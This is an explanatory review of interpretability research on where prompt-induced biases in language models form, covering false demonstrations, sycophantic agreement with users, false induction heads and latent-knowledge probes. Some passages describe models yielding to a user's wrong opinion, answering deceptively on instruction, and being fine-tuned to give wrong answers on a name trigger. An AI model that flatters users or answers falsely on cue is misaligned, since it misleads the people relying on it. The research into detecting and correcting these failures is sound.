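# Whether prompt-induced biases in language models arise at the output or in internal representations of truth

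## What would it mean for a bias to arise at the output rather than inside the model?

Prompt-induced bias is a systematic shift in a language model's answers caused by a feature of the prompt that should not affect them, such as a wrong example or a remark about what the user thinks. Comparing prompts with answers can show that such biases exist, but finding where the error enters the computation requires measurements inside the model. The location affects how the bias can be corrected. If the model works out the right verdict and only the final choice of answer goes wrong, anyone with access to the output scores can correct it by adding a constant. If the prompt changes the computation before that point, the correction has to be made inside the network, and in the worst case there is no correct verdict to recover.

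In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, a multiple-choice question about what Kant thought one could call good without qualification. Given the question alone, the model correctly picks option D, "a good will". When the prompt also contains responses from three other language models, all asserting option A, "right action", it picks A. The question, the options and the model's weights are the same in both runs.

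Pressure from other speakers is one of several forms of the problem. In *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), models given worked examples with wrong labels reproduced the error. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies three biases that need no false statement. A model may prefer some label names to others whatever the input, for instance "positive" over "negative". It may lean towards the label of whichever example comes last. In multiple-choice questions, it may favour an option for its letter or its place in the list. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how a user's opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") can pull the model towards B even when B is wrong.

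### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far.

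Attention heads and feed-forward layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last token can bring in information from an example or an opinion earlier in the prompt. Feed-forward layers work at each position separately, and Zhou and colleagues treat the output of these layers as a sum of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with both kinds of component.

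After the last layer comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix that turns the final state at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In a choice between two answers only the difference between their logits counts. For a model that has to call a statement true or false, the logit margin is

m = logit("true") − logit("false") = u · h,

where h is the final state after normalisation and u is the difference between the two answers' rows in the unembedding matrix. With the choice restricted to these two answers, the probability of "true" is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the model's preferred answer is "true" whenever m is above zero. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe this step as a bottleneck: however much the final state contains, the answer depends on a single number.

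Suppose a true statement has a margin of 1.5 on a neutral prompt, which gives "true" a probability of 0.82. A misleading prompt, such as one whose last few examples are all labeled "false", lowers the margin by 2. The margin is then −0.5, the probability of "true" is 0.38, and the answer changes to "false". For this one statement, the probabilities show how far the margin fell but not whether the change arose at the output or inside the model.

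### Four hypotheses

The unembedding matrix is the same for every prompt, so a prompt can change the state that reaches the readout but not how the readout works. The claim that a bias "arises at the output" is therefore false if taken literally, though a weaker claim does make sense.

That weaker claim is a *threshold offset*. On this hypothesis, the misleading prompt shifts the margins of all questions by about the same amount in the same direction. True statements still get higher margins than false ones, so the output scores preserve the model's ability to tell them apart, but zero is no longer the right threshold for separating them. If the user names a different option each time, the equivalent would be an equal bonus for whichever option the user names.

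In a *late override*, the model reaches an intermediate state that favours the right answer, but components in later layers then add something that outweighs it. One could in principle recover the right answer by stopping the model before those layers.

Under a *representation shift*, the prompt changes how the model encodes whether the statement is true, before an answer forms. The later layers then process the altered encoding as usual. Stopping at an earlier layer would not help much, because the encoding has already changed by then.

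The remaining possibility is that the model forms no correct judgement under the misleading prompt, so there is nothing to override or distort. This is easy to confuse with plain ignorance, so experimenters screen out questions the model can't reliably answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo keep only questions on which the model gives the right answer more than 0.8 probability on the clean prompt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use a stricter screen, swapping the letters or the texts of the options and keeping a question only if the model's preference follows the correct content each time. Such screens establish that the model can reach the answer when nothing misleads it, but leave open whether it also does so in the misled run.

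These hypotheses can overlap, because a threshold offset is a pattern across questions, while an override or a shift happens at some depth in the network. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that in Llama-2 7B, which also has 32 layers, one attention head in layer 16 gives most of its weight to the last example in the prompt, whatever the input to be classified, and pushes the output towards that example's label. Because this push hardly varies from question to question, it would produce an offset in the final margins. But it starts halfway through the network, and every later layer takes the altered state as its input and may build on it.

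Wang and colleagues place the split between the correct answer and the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. They call this late, but a dozen or more layers still follow, so "late" does not mean "at the output" here.

### The tools

The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the state after an intermediate layer, as though the model had to answer there. In the Kant example, the lens first ranks A above D at layer 17. If the lens shows the right answer, that is fairly strong evidence that the information is present at that layer because, as Halawi and colleagues point out, the answer then lies along a direction that the model later decodes from. Failing to show it is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that later layers have yet to convert into an answer. The method also breaks down on some models. *Eliciting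 Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warns that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to internal states with known labels. It can detect information at any layer and in any direction, including information the logit lens misses. Researchers often fit the probe on neutral prompts, freeze it, and apply it to misled runs. The signal it relied on has faded if its accuracy falls to chance, and the state now points towards a wrong answer if accuracy falls below that. In the Kant example, the frozen probe at the last layer gives A with 81% confidence.

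However, the probe was fitted on clean prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same letter, so it could not learn to distinguish them. Near the output, it may well track the answer the model is about to give. The 81% would then be unsurprising and would not show what the middle layers had computed.

*AUROC* is the usual way to grade a probe or a margin. It is the probability that the score ranks a random true case above a random false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on order, adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, while accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply. This makes it the natural test for a threshold offset. It also means AUROC does not measure credence, the degree of confidence in a claim between 0 and 1, because scores of 0.9 and 0.8 rank two statements the same way as scores of 0.2 and 0.1.

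*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If the bias shrinks while accuracy on neutral prompts holds, the component probably contributed to the bias. But Chen and colleagues note that one head may serve several functions, and zeroing it removes them all. Halawi and colleagues add that if a head's output is normally far from zero, zeroing it gives later layers unusual inputs, which can by itself hurt performance.

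*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run into another and measures what changes. Chen and colleagues score the result as

(patched margin − misled margin) / (neutral margin − misled margin),

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. (Their margin compares the answers that the two runs give.) In the running example, if copying a neutral state into the misled run lifts the margin from −0.5 to 1.0, the score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

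Unlike the lens or a probe, patching tests causes, but its results are easy to misread. Copying the neutral state at the last position in the last layer always restores the answer, because that state determines the output. The informative result is the depth at which recovery begins. Kumarappan and Mujoo find no effect at layers 10 to 12, a clear one at layer 14 and nearly complete recovery from layer 18 onwards. These figures indicate where in the network the misleading signal reaches the last token. The signal could have formed earlier at other positions, with attention heads only copying it to the last token in the middle layers.

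Patching can also detect effects that the logit lens misses. In the same Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that a user's wrong opinion starts to have a causal effect at the last token around layer 12, but the lens stays near chance for every option up to layer 16. Using the lens alone would therefore have placed the start of the bias several layers too late.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

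The margin of the true statement in the earlier example could have fallen from 1.5 to −0.5 in at least three ways. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose first that the prompt has produced only a threshold offset, which can't be established from a single statement. Say that two true statements have neutral margins of 3.0 and 1.5, two false ones have −1.0 and −2.0, and the prompt lowers every margin by 2. The margins become 1.0, −0.5, −3.0 and −4.0. Accuracy drops from four out of four to three, but both true statements still rank above both false ones, so the AUROC remains 1. Adding 2 to every margin restores all the neutral answers.

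With a late override, the logit lens at layer 20 might show a margin of 1.2 under both prompts. The remaining layers then add 0.3 in the neutral run and −1.7 in the misled one (ignoring normalisation, which makes the real sums less tidy). In this case, comparing the margins across layers shows that the bias arises late, and ablating the right late heads should bring the misled run's margin back above zero.

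A representation shift would appear earlier. A truth probe at layer 12 would already score the statement lower in the misled run than in the neutral run, and the lens value would be below zero at every layer where it showed a preference, perhaps −0.2 at layer 20 and −0.5 at the end. Ablating late heads would do little to correct the answer, since they only pass on the bias from earlier layers. Copying the neutral run's states into the misled run at layer 12, at all the affected positions, should restore the right answer.

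| Hypothesis | Final margins over many questions | Logit lens in the middle layers | Truth probe in the middle layers | What should restore the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | Same ranking, all moved one way | Depends on where the push enters | Ranks statements as well as before | Adding one constant |
| Late override | Ranking worsens, unless the push is equal for all questions | Right answer leads, then loses | Ranks statements as well as before | Ablating late components |
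| Representation shift | Ranking usually worsens | Right answer may never lead | Scores change with the prompt | Patching in earlier neutral states |
| No correct judgement | Little or no separation of true from false | Right answer never leads | Near chance, even after refitting | Nothing within the misled run |

The bottom two rows are the hardest to tell apart. Wang and colleagues report that the lens never shows a strong preference for the correct answer once the user has stated an opinion, which both hypotheses predict. Fitting a new probe on the misled runs can help. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, the information is still there in a changed form. Otherwise, the judgement may be missing, or it may exist in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

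Villuri and colleagues make a similar diagnosis when the answers themselves are uninformative, using the AUROC of the margin and the AUROC of the probe. A high AUROC for the margin suggests a bad threshold. If the probe's AUROC is high but the margin's is near chance, the internal states contain a verdict that the final readout does not recover. If both are low, access to the internal states does not help, at least with linear methods.

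### Decodable is not the same as used

All of this relies on probes, and a probe can succeed by using information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that high probe accuracy shows that information is present, but not whether the model depends on it. Unused information can persist because of how the residual stream is structured. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, each component takes its input from only some of them, and, as Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in place until another layer actively deletes it. A by-product of an early computation can therefore remain in the stream without any later component using it. Training a probe on labelled data will find any direction that correlates with the labels, including one the model doesn't use.

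One way to test whether a model uses a decodable property is to remove it and see whether behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this method to linguistic properties, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied it to very small models that learn to close nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was and how far apart brackets stood, but removing the directions they found barely changed the models' performance. Masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The removed directions still shouldn't be called unused, because further interventions suggested that they help determine where attention goes. These models are also much simpler than Llama, with only two layers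 and one attention head in each.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the present question. It studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, in runs where the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. It used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an internal state into many separate features, to compare the features that the probe weights most heavily with those to which the model's true/false margin is most sensitive. The overlap was about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

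In a run over 800 statements, removing features that carry a truth signal changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". The removal mostly shifted the margin toward "false" and did not make the model more truthful. Intervening on a direction that the model demonstrably uses therefore does not necessarily switch it between its honest and misled answers.

A model can also use information that probes detect only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influence the predicted count, although probes can decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes decode the count well from these states, but the states no longer influence the prediction. A weak probe result in the middle of a network is therefore poor evidence that nothing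 important happens there.

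## What happens layer by layer when the examples in a prompt are wrong?

Most of the evidence for late override comes from experiments with false demonstrations, which are worked examples with wrong labels. Halawi and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments on 11 models, which ranged from Pythia-410M to GPT-NeoX-20B and included Llama-2 7B and three instruction-tuned models. The models classified text from 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic, paraphrase and inference between sentences. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples (20 for GPT2-XL, which takes shorter prompts), followed by a new text to classify.

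In the main condition, every example was wrong in the same way. A news prompt might label business stories as science, science stories as world news, world news as sport and sport as business. The paper calls these *permuted labels*. A model that loses accuracy on such a prompt could be copying the wrong pattern or making errors that don't follow it. Tasks with more than two labels separate these explanations, because errors that don't follow the pattern would be spread over all the wrong labels. As the number of examples grew, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, chose the label predicted by the permutation more often, reaching about twice the starting rate with 40 examples.

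At that point GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were wrong.

### The critical layers

To find where the wrong labels take effect, the researchers applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the accuracy of the resulting answer. Accuracy tends to rise with depth when the examples are correct, but when their labels are permuted, it follows the same curve only through the early layers and then falls. The researchers define the *critical layer* as the one where the gap between the two curves first reaches half its final size. It lies between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. The position varies far more between models than between tasks, which suggests that it reflects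 how each model distributes computation across its layers.

*Overthinking* means that a model given misleading examples does better if it stops early. GPT-J stopped after layer 16 beat the full model on 15 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets plus two artificial ones). Llama-2 7B stopped after layer 19 did so on all 16, and the other nine models did so on 11 to 14. Model size and instruction tuning made no obvious difference, although when the pressure comes from a user's opinion, the mid-layer advantage appears to shrink as models grow. The wording of the prompt mattered more. Of 15 formats for one set of film reviews, ten produced the rise and fall in accuracy, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy even with correct labels.

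These findings all depend on the logit lens, which gives implausible readings on some models. The *tuned lens* corrects for this by fitting one translation matrix per layer on ordinary text, which converts each layer's state into a form the final decoding step can use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens produces nothing interpretable on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens does. Halawi and colleagues report that the tuned lens's developers also applied it to false demonstrations and found overthinking in further models such as BLOOM-560M. The logit lens fails on BLOOM models, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one decoding method.

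### Could a shifted threshold explain the drop?

The accuracy measure in these experiments excludes any effect of wrong labels that is only a threshold offset. For a task with two labels, it counts an answer as correct when the right label's probability is above that label's median over the whole dataset. The cut-off rises with the number of labels, and with four it is the 75th percentile.

In the earlier example, a prompt lowers the margins of two true statements (3.0 and 1.5) and two false ones (−1.0 and −2.0) by 2 each. The median also falls, from 0.25 to −1.75, so the true statements stay above it and calibrated accuracy remains 100%. Calibrated accuracy can fall only if the prompt changes how the statements rank by margin.

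However, the median removes only the offset that all prompts share. Each test text had its own random examples, so a bias towards, say, the last label in the prompt would vary between texts and survive the correction. Since the researchers drew the labels with equal probability, such a bias should add similar noise under correct and permuted labels, and can't easily explain the gap between them. When they repeated the GPT-J analysis without calibration, the early layers became much noisier, but most datasets still showed overthinking.

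A pure threshold offset therefore does not explain the effect of false demonstrations, at least in these models. The paper's averages over the 14 datasets are mixed evidence on whether late override explains it.

### How much do the late layers account for?

| Model | Last layer kept | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: late layers dropped | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: late layers dropped |
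|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, dropping the late layers raises accuracy under permuted labels by 10.3 points. This recovers about 37% of the 28.1 points that the full model loses when the labels are permuted instead of correct. In GPT2-XL, dropping the late layers recovers 22% of the loss. In GPT-NeoX, it recovers less than one point of a 16.5-point loss, which is within the standard error of about 1.5 points.

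At layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy is 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with incorrect ones. The two would be about equal if the model had reached the same judgement by then under both kinds of prompt and only later layers had spoiled it. Instead, 58% of GPT-J's final gap is present before the layers that supposedly cause it. The figure is 74% in GPT2-XL and 98% in GPT-NeoX.

Part of this comes from the choice of stopping point. GPT-J's curves separate at layers 13 to 14, a little before the stopping point, and those of the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX separate at layers 10 to 13, far before layer 32. Stopping earlier would shrink the gap but also leave the model fewer layers to compute an answer. The separation begins around the middle of GPT-J and in the first third of GPT-NeoX, so "late" overstates how deep in the models it begins.

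Late override does happen in GPT-J. Accuracy falls by ten points after layer 16, so at least ten in every hundred questions must go from a right answer to a wrong one. The remaining loss may occur because the false examples changed the computation before layer 16, or because the right answer is present at that layer in a form that the lens can't decode. Averages don't distinguish these explanations, so a test would have to follow individual questions through the layers.

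Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct. They suggest this comes from a mismatch between training on next-word prediction and the classification task. Some of the advantage of middle layers may therefore be unrelated to false information. This can't explain the results for GPT-J, where stopping early lowers accuracy by 1.5 points with correct labels and raises it by 10.3 with permuted ones. In GPT-NeoX, stopping early adds 0.5 points with correct labels and 0.9 with permuted ones, a difference too small to interpret.

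### False induction heads

The researchers suspected that a model encodes whether an example is right or wrong only after the critical layers. If so, the loss of accuracy should come from late attention heads, which can attend to the late-layer states of earlier examples. They tested this in GPT-J by zeroing either the attention heads or the feed-forward layers in the late layers. Zeroing only the attention heads raised accuracy under permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the feed-forward layers raised it to just 38.0%.

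They then looked for individual heads. Induction heads, a well-known type, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. A *false induction head* would do something similar with categories. Given "beet" as the new item, it would attend to the labels of earlier vegetables, all of which the prompt calls "sport", and so promote "sport". The *prefix-matching score* measures the attention part of this behaviour:

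PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other-class examples) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of possible labels and the attention comes from the final input. With three labels, a head that places 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.2 on the labels of everything else scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to all labels in a balanced prompt scores zero. In the three models for which the paper plots them, the scores stay low in early layers and rise around the critical ones.

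The team computed these scores on an artificial task with plants, sports and animals, chose GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads (about 1% of the total) and set their outputs to zero. Over the 14 real datasets, this cut the gap between correct and permuted prompts by an average of 38.9%, and accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. The same five heads accounted for 31% of the gap under random labels and 15% when half the labels were wrong, while zeroing five random heads widened the gap in both conditions. Zeroing every late attention head in GPT-J narrows the average gap by 40%, so these few heads seem to carry most of what late attention contributes. (The comparison is rough, since the 38.9% averages percentages from datasets with gaps of very different sizes.)

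High scores show where a head attends but not what it writes, so the researchers applied the final normalisation and unembedding to each head's output. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Across 100 random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The 6.5 is good evidence that the five heads favour the false label, but it overstates how strongly, because normalising one head's output on its own scales it up to the size of a full state, while in the real network that output is one small term in a large sum.

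### What does zeroing a head test?

Zeroing a head can hurt accuracy just by giving later layers unusual inputs. Halawi and colleagues suggest this is one reason why removing the false induction heads closes only part of the gap. If they are right, the experiment understates what the heads do. Researchers usually address this problem by replacing a head's output with an average, but the results depend heavily on which average they choose.

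Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept only the heads they thought were responsible for learning from examples and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final position. When they used averages over ordinary text as replacements, the chosen heads preserved none of the correct answer's lead, no better than a random set. When they used values from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger chosen set preserved about 60% of the lead, while a random set preserved none of it.

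It's also uncertain whether the five heads work by copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs compactly encode the task that the examples define. Across 12 models, replacing the outputs of function-vector heads with their averages sharply reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks. In models above a billion parameters, doing the same to induction heads had hardly more effect than removing random heads, provided the experimenters spared heads that ranked near the top for both types.

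The two measures correlate, so a search for induction-like attention can pick out heads whose contribution is more general. GPT-J's five heads did pass a test for promoting the false label, but only on the artificial task. Yin and Steinhardt measured performance with correct examples, so their result gives a reason to doubt that heads found this way work by induction when the examples are wrong, but it doesn't settle the question.

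### Copying an error or learning a rule

A model that follows permuted labels may not be making a mistake. It may have learned a new code from the examples, in which "sport" means vegetable. Halawi and colleagues tested this on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". If the model treated permuted labels as an arbitrary code, the logit lens should show the same pattern for both sets of labels. Accuracy fell in the later layers with both, but stopping at an earlier layer beat chance only when the labels were real words.

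This control, which covers a single dataset, explains where the mid-layer answer comes from. "Positive" is a natural word to follow a favourable review, even for a model that has learned nothing from the examples, but "A" is not. The control doesn't rule out that the later layers learn the new code and apply it to the earlier answer.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. All six models they tested could learn to answer 7. The main evaluation excluded prompts in which the required answer had already appeared, so the models could not have copied it. In Gemma-2 9B, they traced the extra +1 to three groups of attention heads. At each answer in the prompt, one group registers that the answer differs from the expected sum. A second group, the *function induction heads*, retrieves this discrepancy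 at the final equals sign, and a third appears to combine the results just before the output.

Six function induction heads were essential to the off-by-one answers. With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer to 86% of the sums. When the team replaced the outputs of those heads with their outputs from a prompt of true sums, that share fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little. Each of the six heads contributes only part of the function. One promotes the number after the true sum, another promotes all larger digits, and others suppress the sum itself or the number before it.

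Ye and colleagues reinterpret the 2023 results in the same terms. The model first classifies the text, then applies a second step that it has inferred from the examples, such as permuting the labels. This order fits the position of the function induction heads in Llama-2 7B, which lie in layers 29 to 31 of 32. It also means that the late override may come from a mechanism with other uses. Gemma relies on the heads that turn 6 into 7 for letter-shifting ciphers and for its partial success at base-8 addition, so removing them to make a model more truthful could also remove abilities that users want. Inside the model, examples that contain errors may look no different from examples that introduce an unusual rule.

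### Newer models

Few studies have repeated this kind of analysis on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest ones use open-weight models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none reproduces the 2023 design with its permuted labels, layer-by-layer decoding and median threshold.

Gao and Gao's prompts come closest to this case. They gave Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 models 12 examples with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two labels throughout. Half the sum of the margins in the two versions measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B these are 2.9 and 2.5 nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). With swapped labels the two effects nearly cancel, so the model only slightly favours the answer that matches the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context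 Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from behaviour alone, with small models matching the examples about 52% of the time when sentiment labels were inverted.

Larger models follow the exchanged labels more. The margin in favour of the examples rises from about zero in Qwen3-0.6B to 1.05 nats in Qwen3-8B. Over the same range, Gao and Gao found increasing numbers of "brake" heads, which reduce the contribution of word meaning by a total of 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. The override hypothesis predicts such late heads that suppress the natural answer. But word meaning also reaches the answer through the last layers, where it competes with the output of the heads that read the examples. On this account, one late signal outweighs another, rather than later layers overwriting a finished answer. The evidence is limited because the calculation assumes that the two contributions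 simply add, and because the search for brake heads covered only the upper half of each network.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports what looks like the most dramatic case of late override, but shifts in the model's bias between labels could produce the same pattern. Eight examples all labelled "cat" precede a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens shows close to 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. However, the test items were all dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" for every input at layer 10 would also score 100%, and an offset towards "cat" at the end would give 0%. With balanced labels, accuracy also starts near 100% but ends at 49%, which is hard to reconcile with the middle layers having reliably worked out the answer. In Pythia-1B, a standard correction for label bias raised accuracy on this task from 0% to 60%, about what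 the model achieves with balanced examples. The same correction fixed an arithmetic task completely and did nothing for one on negation. Some of these failures therefore look like threshold offsets, unlike the 2023 results.

Liu also tested causes by copying attention outputs at the last token from a balanced run into the misled one. Doing this in layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B's 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, against 0.44 in the balanced run. Layer 7 mattered most, so the effect starts before the midpoint. Zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" did not reduce the error, and it also hurt performance with balanced labels. Other heads apparently compensate, which makes it harder than in GPT-J to find a small set of heads responsible for the error.

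A single wrong example can cause errors. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had Qwen3 and Llama 3 models infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words from examples, one of which was corrupted. Accuracy dropped by 16 points on average and by up to 58, even though correct examples outnumbered the corrupted one by as much as seven to one. On arithmetic problems that Qwen3-4B got right without the corruption but wrong with it, 81% of its wrong answers followed the corrupted example's rule.

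Here, unlike in GPT-J, the correct rule never leads at one layer and then loses to the corrupted rule at a later one. The lens assigns almost no probability to either rule until late in the network, where both probabilities rise together, reaching 0.39 for the correct rule and 0.22 for the corrupted one. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model cannot know the operation without the examples and so has no prior answer for later layers to override. Masking the suspect heads produced relative gains of up to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B but less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. These heads lay in early and middle layers as well as late ones. Linear probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, well before the lens could decode either.

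## Do latent-knowledge probes stay accurate when the prompt misleads?

Probes can detect a correct judgement that the logit lens misses, so they offer a second way to check whether a misled model still represents the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, and tested it on prompts designed to produce wrong answers.

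### Contrast-consistent search

CCS uses a set of yes-no questions, each written out once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The researchers run each text through the model and record the model's internal state at the last token.

The two states differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. Normalisation is meant to remove the first difference: the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then turns each normalised state φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1,

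p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where σ is the logistic function, and θ and b are the values to fit. The fitting minimises the average, over all questions, of

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term enforces consistency by requiring the two texts' probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the texts is true. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term requires at least one probability to be near 0. A probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy the second term, but the first would equal 1. Both terms are small only if the probe confidently accepts one answer and rejects the other.

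The answer is "yes" if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 and the average is 0.85.

Fitting the probe requires no truth labels, but it also doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. A probe that scores false statements near 1 and true ones near 0 also has a loss near zero. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy under both interpretations for each test set and kept the higher figure. This rule would turn an accuracy of 20% into 80%, so the reported accuracy would still be high if a misleading prompt completely reversed the probe's scores.

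On ordinary prompts, CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. (The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its training had included most of the datasets.)

### The misleading prefix

The researchers tried to mislead the models by placing seven questions with absurd answers before each real question. The prefix gives 42 as the square root of banana and the moon as the site of the 1992 Olympics.

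| Model | Own answers, ordinary prompt | Own answers, with prefix | CCS, ordinary prompt | CCS, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |

In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell by 9.5 points, while CCS's accuracy rose by 1.7 points. A uniform shift toward one label can't explain the fall, because the researchers had already set the threshold so that each label got half of the answers.

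Almost all the evidence for the dissociation comes from this one model. The prefix lowered accuracy by between two and three points for T5 and T0 and by less than one for DeBERTa, while RoBERTa and GPT-J did slightly better with it. A stable probe is little evidence of a dissociation in a model that the prompt hasn't misled. GPT-J is also the only one of the six with the same basic design as Llama, so the test provides almost no evidence about the type of model in which other researchers have studied late override.

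Even in UnifiedQA, the false content may not have caused the errors. Burns and colleagues found that models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct, and they suggest that the prefix may hurt because it is unlike the text the model normally receives. With the prefix, numbers and other irrelevant tokens became more likely than "positive" or "negative" as answers to questions about film reviews. Several of the absurd answers in the prefix were numbers, so the model seems to have imitated the prefix to some extent, though perhaps it

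copied the form of the answers more than their falsehood.

The probe's accuracy also depends on which part of the model it reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The figures in the table come from the encoder. When the researchers applied CCS to the decoder's states, the misleading prompt lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. This resembles a late override, but it doesn't show whether the decoder no longer represented the truth or CCS had found a different feature there.

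### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided the problem of prompts that fail to mislead by training models to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets. The training label was the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a fixed rule that was often wrong if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob calls a sum true only if its first digit is one too high. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody".

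The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could have learned to track either the truth or the model's answer, an ambiguity that Jayabahu (2026) analyses in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Bob's prompts separate the two. The team measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

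The ceiling is an average AUROC of 0.89, from a probe fitted to the truth on Alice's prompts. The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, an AUROC of about 0.85. Logistic regression on the state at the end of the prompt recovered 81%, and CCS recovered 66%. When the researchers fitted the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method recovered 75% and CCS 54%.

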